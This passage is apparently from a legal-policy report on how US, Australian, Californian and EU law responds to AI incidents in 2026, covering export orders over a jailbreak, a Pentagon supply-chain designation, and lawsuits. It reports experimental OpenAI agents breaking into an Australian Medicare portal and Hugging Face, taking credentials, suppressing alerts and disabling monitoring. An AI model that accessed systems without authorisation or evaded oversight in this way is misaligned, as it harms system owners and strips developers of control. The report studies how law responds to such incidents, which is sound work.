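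Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. If a chip company in Texas shows its controlled designs to a Chinese engineer, it needs the same permission as if it had sent them to China.

BIS normally creates a control by publishing a rule. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that they did not have to approve an "is informed" letter and that this one had received no interagency review.

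Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

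Both are awkward grounds for this order. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered citizens of every country, including allies. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented, but it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

Commerce may not have followed the procedure required by the provision on emerging technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They read the Act as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and they asked on what basis the department had skipped these steps. Kessler confirmed in testimony that there was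 no interagency review. No court has decided whether an interim control needs one.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers generate the answer and send it back. The customer never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that another company would need to run a copy.

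Commerce had long treated similar services as outside export control. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so it also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover such access. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

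Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the regulations. A deemed export requires a "release", meaning that the foreign national actually learns something about the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should be one.

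The government's best reply is probably that foreign users could distil the models, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Distillation gives the user some of a model's abilities, but it takes a large, deliberate effort that few customers make, so the argument supports a ban on mass querying much better than a ban on all foreign use.

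Rozenshtein suggests instead that some of the models' answers could be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory would avoid the release problem, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, including answers such as recipes and tax advice, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

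The order was therefore strongest against Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights, and weakest against ordinary customers. Enforcing only the stronger part would have preserved public access but shut out some of the engineers who could fix the safeguards.

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for published software. That seems harder to establish, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 widely but had never given the public a copy.

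### How far a company can challenge such an order

Companies usually challenge a federal agency's decision by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from this review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted entirely outside its legal authority. The second argument is difficult to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a desperate last-second pass in American football.

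Anthropic complied and negotiated. On June 23 one of its customers, the software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government in a federal court in Washington. Legion had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under several statutes and argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which some of those statutes protect.

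Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access. As a result, no court has ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export or whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order.

Legion might have struggled to continue in any case. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and an agency that withdraws an order can argue that the dispute is over. The government made this argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a case about computer files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department gave up control of the files. Legion could have answered that Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the requirement. Still, an agency that acts overnight and settles within three weeks can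 usually avoid a final judgment, which leaves the next developer with no precedent to rely on.

### The control on model weights and why published weights escape

The government once had a rule that covered AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It exempted models whose developers had published their weights.

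The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown was still describing a policy of non-enforcement in June 2026. If the rule was never formally rescinded, officials could revive it more easily than they could write a new one. Either way, Commerce was not enforcing any general control on weights when it wrote to Anthropic.

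A rule on exporting model weights would at least avoid the argument over whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export, because a developer who sends weights to a server in another country has plainly sent something out of the United States. But it would do little about jailbreaks, which don't require having the weights.

Published weights are much harder to control. The regulations generally do not cover software that its developer has made freely available to the public, and an attempt to ban such software could face a First Amendment challenge. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because every copy was on servers that it controlled or could cut off. But once a developer has put a model's weights on a public website, thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot delete, even if ordered to.

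Stricter US rules can also push users towards other suppliers. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a CSIS column, the former export control official William Reinsch cites satellites, encryption and night vision equipment as earlier cases in which US controls encouraged foreign competitors. He thinks weak controls are dangerous too, and doubts that any policy avoids both problems. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, although they believe the United States could regulate it better at home.

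### Other federal powers

Congress did not design export law, or the other federal powers that officials might use, to deal with unsafe AI. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, contains an express power to restrict a dangerous model. The table compares the US options.

| Power | What it lets the government do | Main difficulty with a model made in the US | Use in the 2026 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
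| Export controls | Require a licence to send an item abroad or release technology to a foreign national | Using a hosted model may not be an export | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to 30 |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | The statute protects "informational materials" | None known |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies prioritise work for national defence | It is better at compelling a service than at stopping one | Threatened against Anthropic in February |
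| Supply-chain-risk designation | Keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems | The public can still use the model | Anthropic, from March |
| Import restrictions | Ban technology linked to a foreign adversary | They do not cover a domestic developer | None known against a US model |

The emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses for sanctions. They are broader than export law in one respect, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using the Act to control informational materials, such as books and films, and these might include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

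The import restrictions rest on an emergency that Trump declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries' technology. The Commerce Department used them in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and it could try something similar with a Chinese AI service. If the developer had published the model's weights, Americans could still run copies they had already downloaded.

In February the government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act for a different reason. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare because it did not consider the model safe for those uses. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to give way. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Act to make it provide Claude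 without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the meeting, and the judge pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

The government can also use the Act to gather information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

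### The supply-chain designation in two courts

Anthropic did not give way, and Hegseth chose the designation. On February 27 he declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal letters followed in March under two statutes. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

Anthropic won its case in San Francisco on August 27, when the district judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that the designation did not fit the first statute, section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its type. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, but the judge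 held that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on its contract terms.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference. The statute behind this designation, section 4713 of Title 41, covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives.

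That reading is surprisingly broad, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Its effect is limited because the designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government or the public market. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering further review.

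The San Francisco ruling also suggests how Anthropic might have challenged the export order. A retaliation claim rests on the First Amendment, so the exemption in export law would not necessarily block it. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which would have helped such a claim. But the order came from Commerce, not Hegseth's department. Commerce issued it after a specific report about a jailbreak and withdrew it once Anthropic improved its safeguards, so it could have defended itself much better than the Pentagon did.

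### Whether an export order followed the Hugging Face breach

There is no public sign that Commerce issued an export order against OpenAI after the July breach. Reuters called the FTC's probe the first of its kind, which suggests it knew of no such order. Commerce may still have issued one confidentially, since an "is informed" letter goes privately to one company. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it.

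The government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that had hurt nobody, but took no comparable public action when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law explains some of this difference. An export order restricts who may receive a technology, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. A ban on foreign customers would not have stopped those tests, and the research model had no customers. OpenAI had also shut down the models involved before officials had much time to act, whereas Anthropic, according to the government, had refused to withdraw Fable 5.

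At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its late June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. A few weeks later, a GPT-5.6 model took part in the breach during internal testing, which the customer limit did not affect.

Favouritism is still possible. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic. But the facts of the two cases differ too much to prove favouritism, or to show that officials considered a jailbreak more dangerous than a loss of control. The cases do show a gap in the law. Export controls would apply more naturally if an escaped agent copied its own weights to a server abroad, but by then an order to the developer might come too late to get them back.

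## The Australian Medicare portal breach and the duty to report incidents

On June 18, 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on September 10. The government had not detected the break-in on its own.

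Regulators and prosecutors cannot respond to an incident they do not know about, so some laws require AI developers to report serious ones. The main examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws leave a large gap, since none of them would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

### How the agent got in

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and did not intend to release it. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

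The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by Services Australia, and got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

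OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But the government has not published the full report of its review, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

OpenAI's agents also reached three other Australian agencies, with less serious results. In Victoria, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics from a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this data outsiders were allowed to see. In New South Wales, the agents obtained configuration details and logs from a public crime-mapping tool. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove unauthorised access to the Medicare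 portal than to these agencies' systems.

### How the news reached the government

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, according to Information Age, while TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives August 11 as the date of discovery. Both dates are about eight weeks after the agent got in. OpenAI then took four weeks to contact Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

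The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2:42 a.m. on September 10 to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia saw it until a routine check the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Shortening this second delay, which began once the email was sent, would have required a designated recipient who recognised the email's importance. A legal deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened it.

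The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials, meaning passwords, keys or similar data that give access to a system. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the statement that IT-Online reproduces, published 18 days later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this only after sending the email, but an agency that relied on the first notice might not have replaced the credentials quickly. A good reporting rule therefore needs both a deadline for the first report and a duty to correct it.

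Albanese announced the breach on September 23 while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Five days after the announcement, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". The admission is important because a hacking case usually begins with proof that the access was unauthorised.

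### The October hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and he accepted that this was a mistake. He said the email went to a technical inbox and not to a minister because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

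Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes this exchange and reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents, and its review went back to November 2025.

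OpenAI said it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon said this system let the company tell New South Wales about a newer hack within 48 hours. If so, the Medicare delay came mostly from OpenAI's choices rather than from technical difficulty in detecting such behaviour.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, though this is also a company's account of its own search.

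Australian law generally prevents a court from using what a witness tells a parliamentary committee as evidence against the witness or the witness's company. A plaintiff or prosecutor could therefore make little direct use of Kwon's testimony, but could use OpenAI's published apology, which contains much of the same information.

### What Australia could do to a foreign developer

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it a crime to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, punishable by up to two years in prison. The offence can cover conduct in California if the result occurs in Australia, so it could apply to OpenAI. But the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and nobody has alleged that an OpenAI employee wanted the agent to enter the portal.

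The Criminal Code makes it somewhat easier to convict a company than US law does, because a prosecutor can prove the company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. However, someone must have committed the physical act, and the Code attributes to a company only the acts of its employees, officers and agents. An AI agent is probably none of these, for the same reason that it is not an agent in US law, though no Australian court has decided the point.

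Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the breach "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law, and the government set up a taskforce to consider the question. By early November, the Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the police said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action at that stage. They did not say that OpenAI's conduct was legal. Their explanation is weak, because the victim was a government agency that could have made the report itself.

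Australia's existing reporting rules did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The country's data breach law requires an organisation to report the exposure of personal information that it holds, and its infrastructure law puts duties on those who run critical systems. OpenAI ran neither the portal nor its database. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

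The government could have sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but there is no public sign that it did. The government's best leverage over a foreign developer is probably access to the Australian market, since a company that wants Australian customers has a reason to obey the country's regulator even if its staff and computers are elsewhere.

### Australia's proposed law

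On September 24 the government began a review of its response, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient and what AI companies should have to report. On November 10 the government released the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them all and announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator.

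Developers of the most advanced models would have six duties if they wanted to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

- keep security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish a safety framework
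- adapt as standards change.

The first duty would matter most in a case like the Medicare breach, because it would cover models still in development. The government planned to introduce the law in 2027 but had no draft bill, start date or definition of an incident, so any deadline for reporting the breach under that law would be a guess.

The review also asked officials to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, which makes a company guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under the AI offence, prosecutors would not need to find a guilty human mind and could concentrate on what the company did to prevent the harm. They might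 still have to show that the Medicare agent's conduct was "harmful", which is doubtful if it only read statistics and program files. Albanese did not directly say whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Two of the recommendations could conflict. One is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with cybersecurity information that a company volunteers. The other is to explore criminal penalties for serious failures. Developers will report more openly if their reports cannot be used against them, but a report may also be the best evidence of what the developer did wrong. In the Medicare case, the report was the only evidence the government had at first.

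### What the three foreign laws count as an incident

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It requires them to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
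- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon.

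New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a reportable incident more broadly than California does. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. The state adopted California's definition when it amended the Act in 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives the details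 and also asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act. In the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm |
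| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Reports are exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
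| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force during the Medicare events | Yes | No | Reporting duty since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

The American fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. California's maximum fine for one violation would pay for about two days of the review OpenAI described to the Australian committee. A fine of 3% of turnover could be hundreds of times larger.

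### The Medicare dates under each law

Under all three laws, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them would have required a report in June or July. The table uses August 12 as the date of discovery. If OpenAI knew on August 11, each deadline would fall a day earlier.

| Rule, if it had applied | Last day to report | Days before OpenAI's email of September 10 | Whether the breach qualified |
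|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | August 27 | 14 | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | August 15 | 26 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act without the code | No fixed day | Cannot be calculated | Probably not |
| EU code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 | Arguable |

The breach doesn't qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53 because it caused too little harm. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agent, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The agent also carried out something like a cyberattack without human oversight, which is conduct that can count as a catastrophic risk, but it caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is also no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. It got past Services Australia's controls, but the fourth category concerns only the developer's own controls.

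The same reasoning would exclude many of the more than 80 losses of control that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report one only if someone was hurt or the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

New York's amended definition leads to the same result. The state's original version would have given officials a better argument, because nobody had asked the model to break into a government portal. They would still have had to show that the break-in was evidence of an increased risk of mass harm, and OpenAI could have replied that breaking into a badly secured statistics page was weak evidence of that. Kwon told the Australian committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

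The EU's definition covers less extreme harm but probably still excludes the breach. The portal kept running, the agent apparently saw no personal information, and any damage to property was slight. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better. An agent ran commands on a government server and took credentials, which most security staff would consider serious. But OpenAI could point out that Albanese described the consequences as minor.

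OpenAI would also have a good argument that the Act did not cover this model at all. The Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell this one. The Commission's best reply would be to cite its 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. If the Medicare agent ran on a version of a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the duty to report might apply. California's law is clearer on internal use because it requires the official reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved the internal use of a model.

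Even a reportable breach might not have led to a warning for Australia. Under SB 53, reports go to a California emergency office that can share them with other state agencies and the federal government, but the developer does not have to tell the victim. Here the victim was Services Australia, which needed to know so that it could fix the vulnerability and replace its credentials.

### Whether a lower threshold would help

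A simple alternative would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. This rule would cover the Medicare portal and Hugging Face cases without requiring anyone to estimate deaths or damage. Authorities would also learn about harmless events that warn of possible harm, which the OECD calls hazards, while there was still time to act.

OpenAI's figures suggest that regulators could cope with the number of reports, since notices to just over 100 organisations are manageable for a national agency. Near misses, such as the agents' failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare, would be far more numerous, so regulators could ask for those in a periodic summary. California already collects such summaries about catastrophic risks from internal use.

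A lower reporting threshold would not ensure that developers discover incidents. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach and began looking only because of Hugging Face. A developer that never checked its old logs would have nothing to report, so it would miss no deadline. Reporting laws therefore depend on a separate duty to monitor agents, which is partly why Australia's proposed security controls may matter more than its reporting deadline.

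Reporting duties also help prosecutors, who can prosecute a false report without proving that anyone intended the original accident. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, admitted in 2024 to filing a false report about its crash with a pedestrian.

### Powers to inspect and withdraw a model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish and report information. Neither gives an agency an express power to enter a developer's offices, test its models or take one off the market. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. To stop a dangerous test, California would need a court order under another law, such as those it used in its November suit against OpenAI.

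The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use them in roughly this order:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the model's programming interface or to its source code.
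3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act or, when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk.
4. It can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores one of these measures. It can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding. Washington settled the Fable 5 dispute in a similar way, but EU law states the grounds for action and gives the developer procedural rights.

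As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a developer under these powers or withdrawn a general-purpose model. The powers were only four months old, and requests for information can remain confidential, so officials did not necessarily ignore the summer's incidents.

The power to withdraw a model from the European market also would not have applied in June, because the Medicare agent ran on a model that had never been on that market. The Commission could perhaps have asked about the incident if it had evidence that the same weaknesses affected a model on sale in Europe, but stopping an internal test in the United States would have been much harder. Australia's promised rules on security during development would address such tests directly, but the regulator would still need a way to inspect computers in another country.

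## The civil suits over the Hugging Face breach

In the autumn of 2026, three sets of plaintiffs sued in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on September 29. Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four of its competitors on November 12, and California sued OpenAI on November 16.

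Hugging Face is not a party to any of these cases. The plaintiffs rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows suits over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and does not require that the agents entered the plaintiff's own computers.

| | LASST v. OpenAI | Four nonprofits v. five developers | California v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | LASST | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | The attorney general, for the people of California |
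| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | OpenAI Group PBC, the OpenAI Foundation and up to 100 unnamed parties |
| Claims | UCL, relying on the state's hacking law and on unfairness | UCL, relying partly on public nuisance | UCL and public nuisance |
| What they want | An injunction and lawyers' fees, but no damages | An order to stop developing and deploying new models | Injunctions, civil penalties, repayment of money and surrender of profits |
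| Defendants' public reply | OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" | Meta declined to comment; the others did not immediately respond | OpenAI says the state is singling it out |
| Status by December 2026 | No known ruling | No known ruling | No known ruling |

OpenAI Group PBC is the company that builds and sells the models, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls it.

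### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the Penal Code, is a criminal law, but it also lets the owner of a computer or data sue a hacker who causes a loss. Hugging Face could ask for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, an injunction, lawyers' fees and, if the conduct was bad enough, punitive damages.

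Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, ruled out suing within weeks. He told CNN that the company had about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers, according to the Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He also said that the AI field needed cooperation more than confrontation.

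Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI to release the complete traces of what its models did and to give researchers $100 million worth of computing power to build defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over the traces, at least to Hugging Face's lawyers. OpenAI was free to refuse his public requests, and it did not publicly agree to either one at the time.

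LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thinks there are "structural reasons" why Hugging Face has not sued. He decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company, California Political Review reports. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and might well prefer to avoid a fight with a large customer. But Delangue had declined to sue about a month before Nvidia announced the purchase, so the sale cannot fully explain the decision.

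Hugging Face could still change its mind and sue. The CDAFA gives victims three years to file, so the company has until at least July 2029 unless it waives the claim. Users whose private data the agents copied might also have claims if they could show that the copying caused them a loss.

### What the complaints allege

LASST's complaint focuses on decisions that people at OpenAI made. The company switched off the filters that restrain its public models, gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and kept testing after signs of trouble. Most of the complaint's facts come from OpenAI's technical report and the outside review by Wijk and colleagues, so OpenAI would find them hard to deny. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. According to LASST, agents first reached the internet by May 26 and took control of OpenAI's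 package software on June 26, nine days before OpenAI took it offline.

California makes similar allegations about the breach and also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured people it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint includes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as the Associated Press describes. This helps the state argue that the danger continued after OpenAI promised to fix it.

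Whitmer is also one of the lawyers for the four nonprofits, which make the broadest case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that all five developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Their examples include an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack a university's digital library. They also quote the developers' own warnings. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told potential investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

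Such warnings are useful evidence that the companies saw a risk, but much weaker evidence that a particular company broke the law. An executive can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still run a careful laboratory. The nonprofits will need to show what each defendant did wrong, and four of the five had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

### The 80 incidents reported to California

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

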